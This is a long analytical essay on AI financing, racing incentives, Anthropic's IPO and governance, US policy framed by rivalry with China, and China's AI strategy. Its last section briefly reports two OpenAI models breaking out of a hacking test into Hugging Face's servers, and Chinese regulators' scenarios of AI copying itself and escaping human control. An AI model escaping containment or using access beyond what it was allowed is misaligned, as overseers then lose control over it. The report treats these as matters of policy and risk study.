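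Some of the money comes from suppliers who invest in their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic could not pay for what it had ordered, Amazon and Google would lose both a large customer and part of their investment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others.

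The Bank put the total exposure of six companies (the usual five and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). Exposure here means their existing debt plus leases, purchase orders and guarantees, rather than what they might lose, so the total overlaps heavily with the $3 trillion of commitments.

AI developers have also made large spending commitments. On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and its filing revealed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so $800 billion is about 12 years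 of revenue at that rate.

Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year. But it needs to keep growing very fast to pay for what it has ordered, and that growth depends on having a model that customers prefer. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by Anthropic's standards and attributes largely to a period when its models compared less well with those of its rivals. Holding back a good model can slow such a company's growth within a few months.

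Many other people have a stake in the boom through pensions invested in American shares. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

The American economy depends less on AI spending than is often assumed. Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Rising share prices also make people feel richer and spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. These estimates offer little support for the argument that slowing AI down would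 wreck the economy.

### When a disaster would cost more than the company is worth

A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If more testing would remove the danger but cost $20 billion in lost sales, the shareholders would be $10 billion better off, on average, skipping the testing.

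Lawyers call someone who can't pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to large companies and cites strong evidence for it from cases of environmental damage. One remedy is compulsory insurance with premiums based on risk, which makes the company pay for the expected damage in advance, a little at a time. A company has no reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, since it couldn't pay for the damage anyway.

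Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes following the nuclear power industry by making the developer alone pay for a catastrophe, even if it had done nothing wrong, but only up to a fixed amount. Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, and insurers can cover a known maximum more easily. Victims or taxpayers would still bear any damage above the cap.

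Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. This is largely because the purpose of a prospectus is to tell buyers of shares what they could lose. In the example above, it would cover the $10 billion and leave out the other $490 billion.

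A more valuable company also has more to lose, which may make it more careful. A start-up worth $1 billion risks very little by being careless, while a company worth $2 trillion, the value Anthropic was reportedly seeking, could pay in full for the damage from a $100 billion cyberattack and would want to prevent one. This argument is good when applied to accidents of that size, but it is weaker for a company that is falling behind, because much of its value will disappear anyway if it loses the race. It also doesn't help much with the very worst disasters, though the company's leaders would be among the victims and presumably care about more than the share price.

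In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan shows how competition can make companies ignore even losses they would bear themselves. Suppose that AGI is worth $10 trillion to the first company to build it and $2 trillion to the second, and that building it brings an expected loss of $12 trillion to both, whoever is first. The first company ends up $2 trillion worse off and the second $10 trillion worse off, so each would prefer that nobody built it. But a company that expects its rival to go ahead is $8 trillion better off being first, however large the disaster is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which companies race toward a loss.

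The disaster can be left out of the comparison only because it is equally likely whoever wins. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has another reason to race, because it expects that winning would make the disaster less likely. If every company thinks this about itself, they will all hurry. Tan's remedies include making the winner share the prize and holding each company liable for its own accidents. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes a voluntary fund, financed by the gains from racing less, to speed up safety research.

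*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on older models of companies racing for a patent and separates three reasons a company might hurry: it wants its profits sooner, others would bear part of any harm, and it fears that a rival will win. Liability can weaken the second reason, but a company that pays for all the damage it causes may still race because of the other two.

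### Anthropic's attempt to limit investors' power

If investors push companies to take risks, a company might try to give them less say. Anthropic has gone unusually far in this direction. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out several classes of shares with very different powers:

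- Class A: the shares on sale to the public, with one vote each but never more than 49.9 per cent of the total.
- Class F: a single share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.
- Class T: a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, choose most of the board.
- Class N: shares without votes, mostly for business partners such as Amazon and Google.
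- Class E: shares that give employees a vote on a few matters.

Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If they can't agree on how to vote, their votes follow those of the public. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good corporate board than a body that understands AI safety. Its four members are the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

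Founder control is common in technology and usually has nothing to do with safety. Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual for its trust and for its founders' pledges to each give away 80 per cent of their stakes. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth around $14 billion before the sale. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but the causes they support would still gain.

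This arrangement should protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders who want to replace them for delaying a product, but not from customers who might leave, landlords who expect rent, or rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to build better AI. In the contest model, a company run entirely by its founders would spend as much as one run by investors if both valued winning equally.

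### Is the boom a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for shares than future profits can justify, often because they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. In *What the AI Bubble Means for the Economy*, Baker thinks this is happening now, as it did with internet companies in the late 1990s. By most measures, American share prices are at record highs relative to profits, and Baker argues that even an old company like Microsoft is priced more like a start-up. The consulting firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off.

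*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that it had so far had only a small effect on productivity. It also found that the companies that make the models had grown extremely fast. Some internet companies of the 1990s had hardly any revenue, while Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit margin of 11 per cent in the third quarter.

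By a rough calculation, the companies would need about $180 billion a year after running costs, for six years, to recover the $800 billion they are spending in 2026 with a return of 10 per cent. Another year of similar spending would add another $180 billion a year. Anthropic's sales are running at about $67 billion a year, and part of that goes on salaries and other costs. But its sales would reach almost $300 billion within a year if they kept growing at their third-quarter rate. Growth that fast can't last for long, though a few more quarters of it would make the spending look much more reasonable.

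The demand is real, but some share prices may be much too high. Likewise, investors in 1999 were right about the internet but lost a lot of money on internet shares. The spending plans depend on several more years of rapid growth, and Wachter and Wachter think the big companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't keep up.

Furman's simulation suggests that if the boom ended, the United States would lose about half a percentage point of growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would be a slowdown but not a recession. But the model treats a crash as roughly a boom in reverse, so it leaves out the defaults that a crash can cause. The damage could be worse if lenders, suppliers and customers depend on one another as closely as the Bank of England says.

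A crash would slow the race without stopping it. Data centres would still exist after their owners went bankrupt, and the survivors could buy or rent them cheaply. If a crash halved a prize of $10 trillion and left two of five rivals in business, total spending in the contest model would fall by more than two-thirds, from $8 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Each survivor, however, would spend only about a fifth less than before. Companies close to bankruptcy might also take more risks, because they would have little left to lose.

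If share prices fell, governments would matter more to AI investment, because beating a rival country would be as valuable to them as before. American AI investment depends more on a few listed companies than Chinese investment does, so a crash would probably hurt the United States more. The US government would then have to decide whether to let its companies cut back or pay them to continue.

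## How rivalry with China shapes American policy toward AI companies

The American government speeds up AI companies' building permits, buys their products and tries to shield them from state laws. Officials often justify this help by pointing to China. The rivalry also gives officials reasons to control the companies, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. The companies also cite China, sometimes to support opposite policies.

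### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, is the main statement of the Trump administration's AI policy. It begins with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compares this to the space race. The introduction refers to "global competitors" without naming China, but later sections include plans to test Chinese models for censorship and to counter Chinese influence in international organisations.

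In this plan, winning mostly means getting the world to use American AI. The White House expects the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain most of the economic and military benefits. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who wants as much of the world's AI use as possible to run on American models and hardware. Krishnan has also called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Biden's officials also spoke of a race, but they worried more about China reaching AGI first.

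The plan called for agencies to find and remove federal rules that slow AI down. It also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they put too heavy a burden on AI companies. Alongside this deregulation, it included research on how to understand and control AI systems, and it gave the government a leading part in testing frontier models for national security risks.

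### Permits, power and land

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order on data-centre construction. Under the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a project qualifies for help if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. Officials can also designate other projects as qualifying. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, so nearly every large AI data centre would qualify.

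The order offers several kinds of help:

- Agencies look for exemptions from environmental review and create new ones.
- The government offers sites on federal land, including military bases.
- The Commerce Department organises financial support, which can include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives.

Federal funding alone can trigger an environmental review. Under the order, agencies must presume that it doesn't when it covers less than half of a project's cost. The government could therefore lend about $20 billion to a $41 billion campus without the loan alone triggering a review.

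The order gives national security and economic prosperity as its reasons and does not mention China. The White House's online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* does. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and it presents faster permits as part of the answer. The comparison is fair, since China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2023, according to CSIS. But companies that can't get enough power would want faster permits regardless of China. Trump's order replaced one on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six days before leaving office.

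### Public money and the Manhattan Project proposal

The most ambitious proposal for public spending came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the government to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give them priority for scarce supplies. The government would therefore pay private companies to go faster, and would not necessarily build a secret state laboratory.

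Congress did not need to fund spending on the scale of the original Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year at its peak. The four biggest private spenders plan to spend more than 2 per cent of GDP in 2026.

The idea of a Chinese Manhattan Project predates the commission's report. Transformer recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

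Defence companies had more success. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, less than 1 per cent of what the big cloud companies spent that year.

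The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel is another form of support. CSIS sees it as a sign that Washington prefers to pick winning companies, while Beijing more often supports whole sectors and lets companies compete. Picking companies could waste money and weaken competition. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* also criticises the administration for letting companies sell advanced chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay ahead.

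The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that framing AI development as an arms race helps American AI firms win support from their own government and perhaps from others. Direct federal payments are still small compared with the companies' own budgets, so the firms have so far benefited more from permits and political protection.

### Attempts to override state laws

American states have passed many AI laws, and companies would rather follow a single national rule, or none. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. The Action Plan, released the same month as the vote, took a less direct approach. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI money, though it said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

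Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an order in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Because a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, the order directs officials to identify state laws they consider onerous, challenge them in court and restrict funding to the states that keep them. According to Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, the order's stated aim is to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance".

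Only Congress can settle the question for the whole country. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow.

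Opponents of regulation often argue that it would help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a congressional hearing at which the way to beat China was said to be faster innovation without European-style rules. This argument depends on how much a law slows American companies and whether Chinese companies can avoid it. A state law can apply to any company that sells in that state, including a Chinese one, though California would struggle to enforce a rule against a developer in Beijing that gives its model away. A law that costs a company a few million dollars is unlikely to change who leads, but one that delayed every new model by six months could eliminate most of the American lead.

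### How rivalry also led to controls

Officials who see AI as a strategic weapon have reason to monitor the companies that make it as well as help them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the best new models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require companies to get a licence.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market will probably be more reluctant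 to refuse a voluntary test.

Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. A model that people in other countries can use over the internet is a kind of export, which presumably allowed the department to apply these rules to a product launch in America. Anthropic had urged Washington to tighten export controls on chips to slow China down before the government used similar powers against the company.

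The public can't tell how much China influenced these decisions. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details about the testing framework. Officials may have worried about Chinese spies, criminals with a powerful hacking tool, or both.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who decides how the armed forces use AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more often associated with suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

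Anthropic won one case and lost another, under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

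Rivalry with China helps explain why neither side gave way easily in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. If the Pentagon expects to depend on AI in a war with China, it will not want a supplier to decide which uses are acceptable. Anthropic is an American company that also wants to beat China, but this did not protect it in the dispute.

### How companies use the China argument

In 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* compares what AI companies submitted. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic warned of China's efforts to build AI with both civilian and military uses, and Google warned of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, from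 faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules for training data.

Opponents of AI regulation also invoked China in their campaigns. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. The same year, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund says it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", among others.

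Companies use the rivalry with China to argue for different policies. Anthropic says selling chips to China would help a dangerous rival. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position fits its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants Chinese customers.

Some AI company leaders have changed their minds about racing China. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, recalls in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 Amodei supported trying to win it. Self-interest could explain the change, but DeepSeek's progress had also given people better reasons to take Chinese AI seriously.

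### Who created the race narrative

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most direct attempt to find out who promotes the idea of a race. It traces when technology companies and their allies cited competition with China and which policies they wanted. Lu's account in Transformer draws on advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and the links between companies, foundations, think tanks and officials.

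According to this account, American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 AI plan, and companies soon cited them in policy debates. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the same fear to argue for larger military budgets.

American policy then turned to slowing China down. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Biden restricted chip exports the following year. Lu points to a small network around this policy, including the think tanks RAND and CSET, several White House advisers, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded both think tanks and has close ties to Anthropic.

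Under Trump, a different group gained influence and cited the race with China to argue for deregulation and exports. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

This evidence shows convincingly that companies promoted the idea of a race and often stood to gain from it, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the policies. A history of lobbying can't show what officials would have done without it, and officials had their own sources on China. The lobbyists also lost important fights, including the 99 to 1 vote on state laws. The critics have connections too, as Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

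In "The most dangerous fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world permanently. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could come true, because China might start racing if it became convinced that America was trying to dominate it.

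Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about superintelligence, so it is compatible with China competing for chips, customers and military power. It depends mainly on what the Chinese government wants. If China secretly had a large programme to build superintelligence, the story of a race to build it would be true no matter who had profited from telling it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found the same thinking in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. One assumption that senators and executives shared was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Altman, for example, connected AI to small businesses, even though the largest technology companies often buy promising start-ups or hire away their founders. Senators are less likely to challenge an assumption in a hearing when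 they share it with the executives.

### The case that the threat is real

People who favour a strong response to China argue that the country can be dangerous even if it is not racing to superintelligence. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, points to Chinese laws that compel companies to share sensitive data with the state, and to a policy of combining civilian and military technology. Kennedy describes the rivalry as "a contest of systems" in which it matters who sets the rules as well as who has the fastest model. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, argued in a debate reported by IT Brief UK that the United States cannot afford to lose its first-mover advantage. Hurd also complained that Chinese companies could operate in America but American ones could not in China.

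Triolo disagrees about the military danger, arguing that the Chinese companies that build the best models are civilian and have few or no links to the armed forces. Even without such links, Chinese law gives the state ways to obtain the companies' technology, and an army can use an open-weight model without asking its developer. A Chinese model that can build complete cyberattacks is also a problem for American hospitals and power companies, even if its developer only wanted to sell software.

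According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei also think that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety, while one that is only just ahead would risk losing its lead if it slowed down.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to let America pull ahead without starting a war, and then accept American terms. American leaders would have to use the lead for safety instead of trying to extend it, and resist using superintelligence to keep themselves in power.

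The security argument justifies protecting model weights from theft, defending computer networks and watching what the Chinese military does with AI. These measures would make sense even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. The security argument is a much weaker reason to change copyright law or cancel state rules on consumer chatbots. To justify those changes, someone would have to show that the existing rules slow American companies and that the delay would make the country less safe.

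### How much companies would have spent without China

According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), supporters of the Stargate venture justify it by the need to compete in the AI race. But companies can cite national rivalry when they announce a project and still build it mainly to make money.

The timing of the surge in AI spending suggests that China was not the main cause. China published its AI plan in 2017, and the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, yet the big cloud companies spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022. The surge came after ChatGPT, and spending was already growing quickly in 2024, before DeepSeek frightened investors in January 2025. DeepSeek also showed that companies could build good models cheaply, which for a while looked like a reason to spend less.

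*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the race with China is largely a fiction and that the real race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. In the simple contest model, five equal American companies competing for a $10 trillion prize spend $1.6 trillion each. If an equally strong Chinese company joins them, each spends $1.39 trillion, because an extra dollar now adds less to its chance of winning. Total spending rises slightly, but the American companies spend 13 per cent less.

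Rivalry between the governments can push spending up again if Washington increases the reward for winning or pays some of the costs. So far it has not paid much. The 2025 tax break for new equipment saves companies about 2 per cent of the equipment's cost compared with deducting it over five years, assuming a 21 per cent tax rate and 7 per cent interest. Congress might well have passed the tax break without the rivalry with China.

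For government help to account for even a tenth of what AI companies spend, the companies would have to expect government rewards worth about 9 per cent of the prize. Spending of $3 trillion would imply a prize of $3.75 trillion, so those rewards would have to be worth about $330 billion. No AI company has government contracts anywhere near that size.

Companies would therefore probably have spent at least nine-tenths as much without China. This rough estimate could be too high if faster permits make a big difference or if investors expect the government to rescue a failing AI company. But permits mostly affect when and where companies build, and Washington has not promised anyone a rescue. If a crash ended private investment, the commission's plan for long government contracts would look much more attractive to the companies, which could already cite rivalry with China to argue for it.

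## What China is trying to achieve

The Chinese government is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy and to depend less on foreign chips. Several of China's leading companies want to build AGI, and during 2026 their executives have talked more openly about AI that improves itself. There is no public evidence of a government project to build superintelligence, though outsiders could miss one in its early stages.

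### State plans and public money

China's 2017 AI plan described a kind of race. According to JPMorganChase, China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world in 2030. Later plans focus more on using AI. The State Council's AI+ directive of August 2025 set no date for AGI, but called for smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

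China's five-year plan from early 2026 treats AI as a way to upgrade industry. Its priorities are chips, computing power and "embodied intelligence" (robots and other machines that AI controls). More chips and computing power would help with superintelligence as well as with factories, so these priorities don't show whether the government also wants superintelligence.

In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said China's leaders care more about AI than about any other technology, but see it as something that helps a huge number of industries. He thinks they are less drawn than Americans to asking whether each new result means AGI is close. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* found that Chinese official statements describe AI as a race less often than American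 ones do. This is weak evidence about China's intentions, because a country that wants allies in the developing world has a diplomatic reason to sound cooperative.

The government's past behaviour is better evidence of its aims. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and light regulation from 2017 to early 2020, followed by a "Crackdown Era" in which the party reasserted control over technology companies until late 2022. The crackdown suggests that Beijing did not then expect the first superintelligence to decide the future, because it spent more than two years restricting the companies most likely to build it. The same history shows that Beijing can change policy quickly.

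China's largest known AI-related state fund invests in chip factories and equipment, and companies compete for state support mostly at the local level. CSIS notes that this support often goes to whole sectors, which encourages companies to undercut one another. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by 33 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Such price wars spread a product quickly but leave companies with little money for an enormous training run.

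### Why Beijing might prefer a narrower bet

CSIS describes a three-part strategy: investing in core industries, developing reliable open platforms that anyone can build on, and integrating AI throughout the economy. Most of the money goes to manufacturing and consumer services. The theory is that a model adapted to a particular job, such as finding faults on a production line, will pay for itself sooner than a general-purpose frontier model. Cheap models should also sell well in developing countries, where customers who build on Chinese technology may stay with it.

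This strategy appeals to Beijing because it works with second-best chips, China already has the factories, and the country would be less exposed to a crash if AGI takes longer than American investors expect. The government also needs growth soon. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to a property slump and youth unemployment above 17 per cent, though it saw these as reasons to doubt that China could pay for AI throughout its economy.

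It is not clear that the bet is working. CSIS collected three surveys of AI use, and they disagree about which country is ahead.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
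| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, so the same survey puts China ahead by number of users and the United States ahead by share of population. China's lead in robots is much clearer. But Chinese companies have been slow to move to cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and update AI across a large business.

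Fu (2025) found in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* that a growing group of influential people in China's media, universities and policy circles think AI may not deliver the expected growth and that local governments are wasting resources on it. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that concern about unemployment from AI has also risen sharply over two years, apparently including among senior officials. Fear of layoffs may lead the government to slow the spread of AI in offices and factories, regardless of its views on AGI.

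### What the companies want

In September 2025 Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to describe a future that would need vast amounts of it.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, made similar remarks in private. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors showed Liang to be devoted to building AGI. Liang was trying to impress the investors, but he presumably did not expect the public to read his remarks, and DeepSeek has also publicly described AGI as its goal.

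Executives have since said more specifically that they would get there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. By November, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

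Werbach's 2025 judgement that AGI matters less to China's leading developers therefore looks dated. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier for thinking so. He also said that they see themselves as fast followers, expecting to borrow the results of American companies' hard work on security and on making models behave as intended. A company with that strategy can want AGI very much and still see little reason to spend money on reaching it first.

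Chinese researchers also often have a different kind of AGI in mind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to expect it to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Many Americans instead imagine a sudden leap in software. Robots have to wait for real objects to move, which slows their learning, so this path would give rivals more time to catch up and make a small lead less valuable.

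The blogger jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That fits most of the statements, though clearly not Wu's. It may also explain why Chinese executives talk less about extinction than American executives do. Someone who expects AI to be about as capable as a good engineer has less reason to fear it than someone who expects it to far surpass everyone.

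### Giving the models away

Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are all open-weight models, as Zhou Li notes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), an essay for a Chinese reading society. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and placed fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. These models cost much less to use than comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth as much.

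Releasing open weights suits China's bet on spreading AI better than it suits a race that only one country can win. Open weights win customers who would not trust a Chinese server, and they allow a company that is short of chips to leave users to run the model themselves. But they also let anyone in California download K3, study it and build on it. American businesses already use Chinese models, and Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS.

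But a developer in second place gives away little that the leader doesn't already have. Publishing may just be good business for a follower, so it is weaker evidence of what Moonshot or DeepSeek would do with a model that was clearly the best in the world. If one of them took the lead and stopped publishing, that would suggest that its aims had changed or that the government had intervened.

### What officials say about danger

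The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) dates Chinese regulators' first explicit scenario of losing control of AI to a safety framework of September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "preventing loss of control". Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect said in an interview with Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that a third version followed in September 2026 and names the danger again.

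In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", a phrase that soon reappeared in party commentary. That same month, two OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Zhong Yan argued in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), published on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that loss of control was a real risk and that America's lax, market-led approach had invited it. Zhong called for governing AI faster while continuing to develop it.

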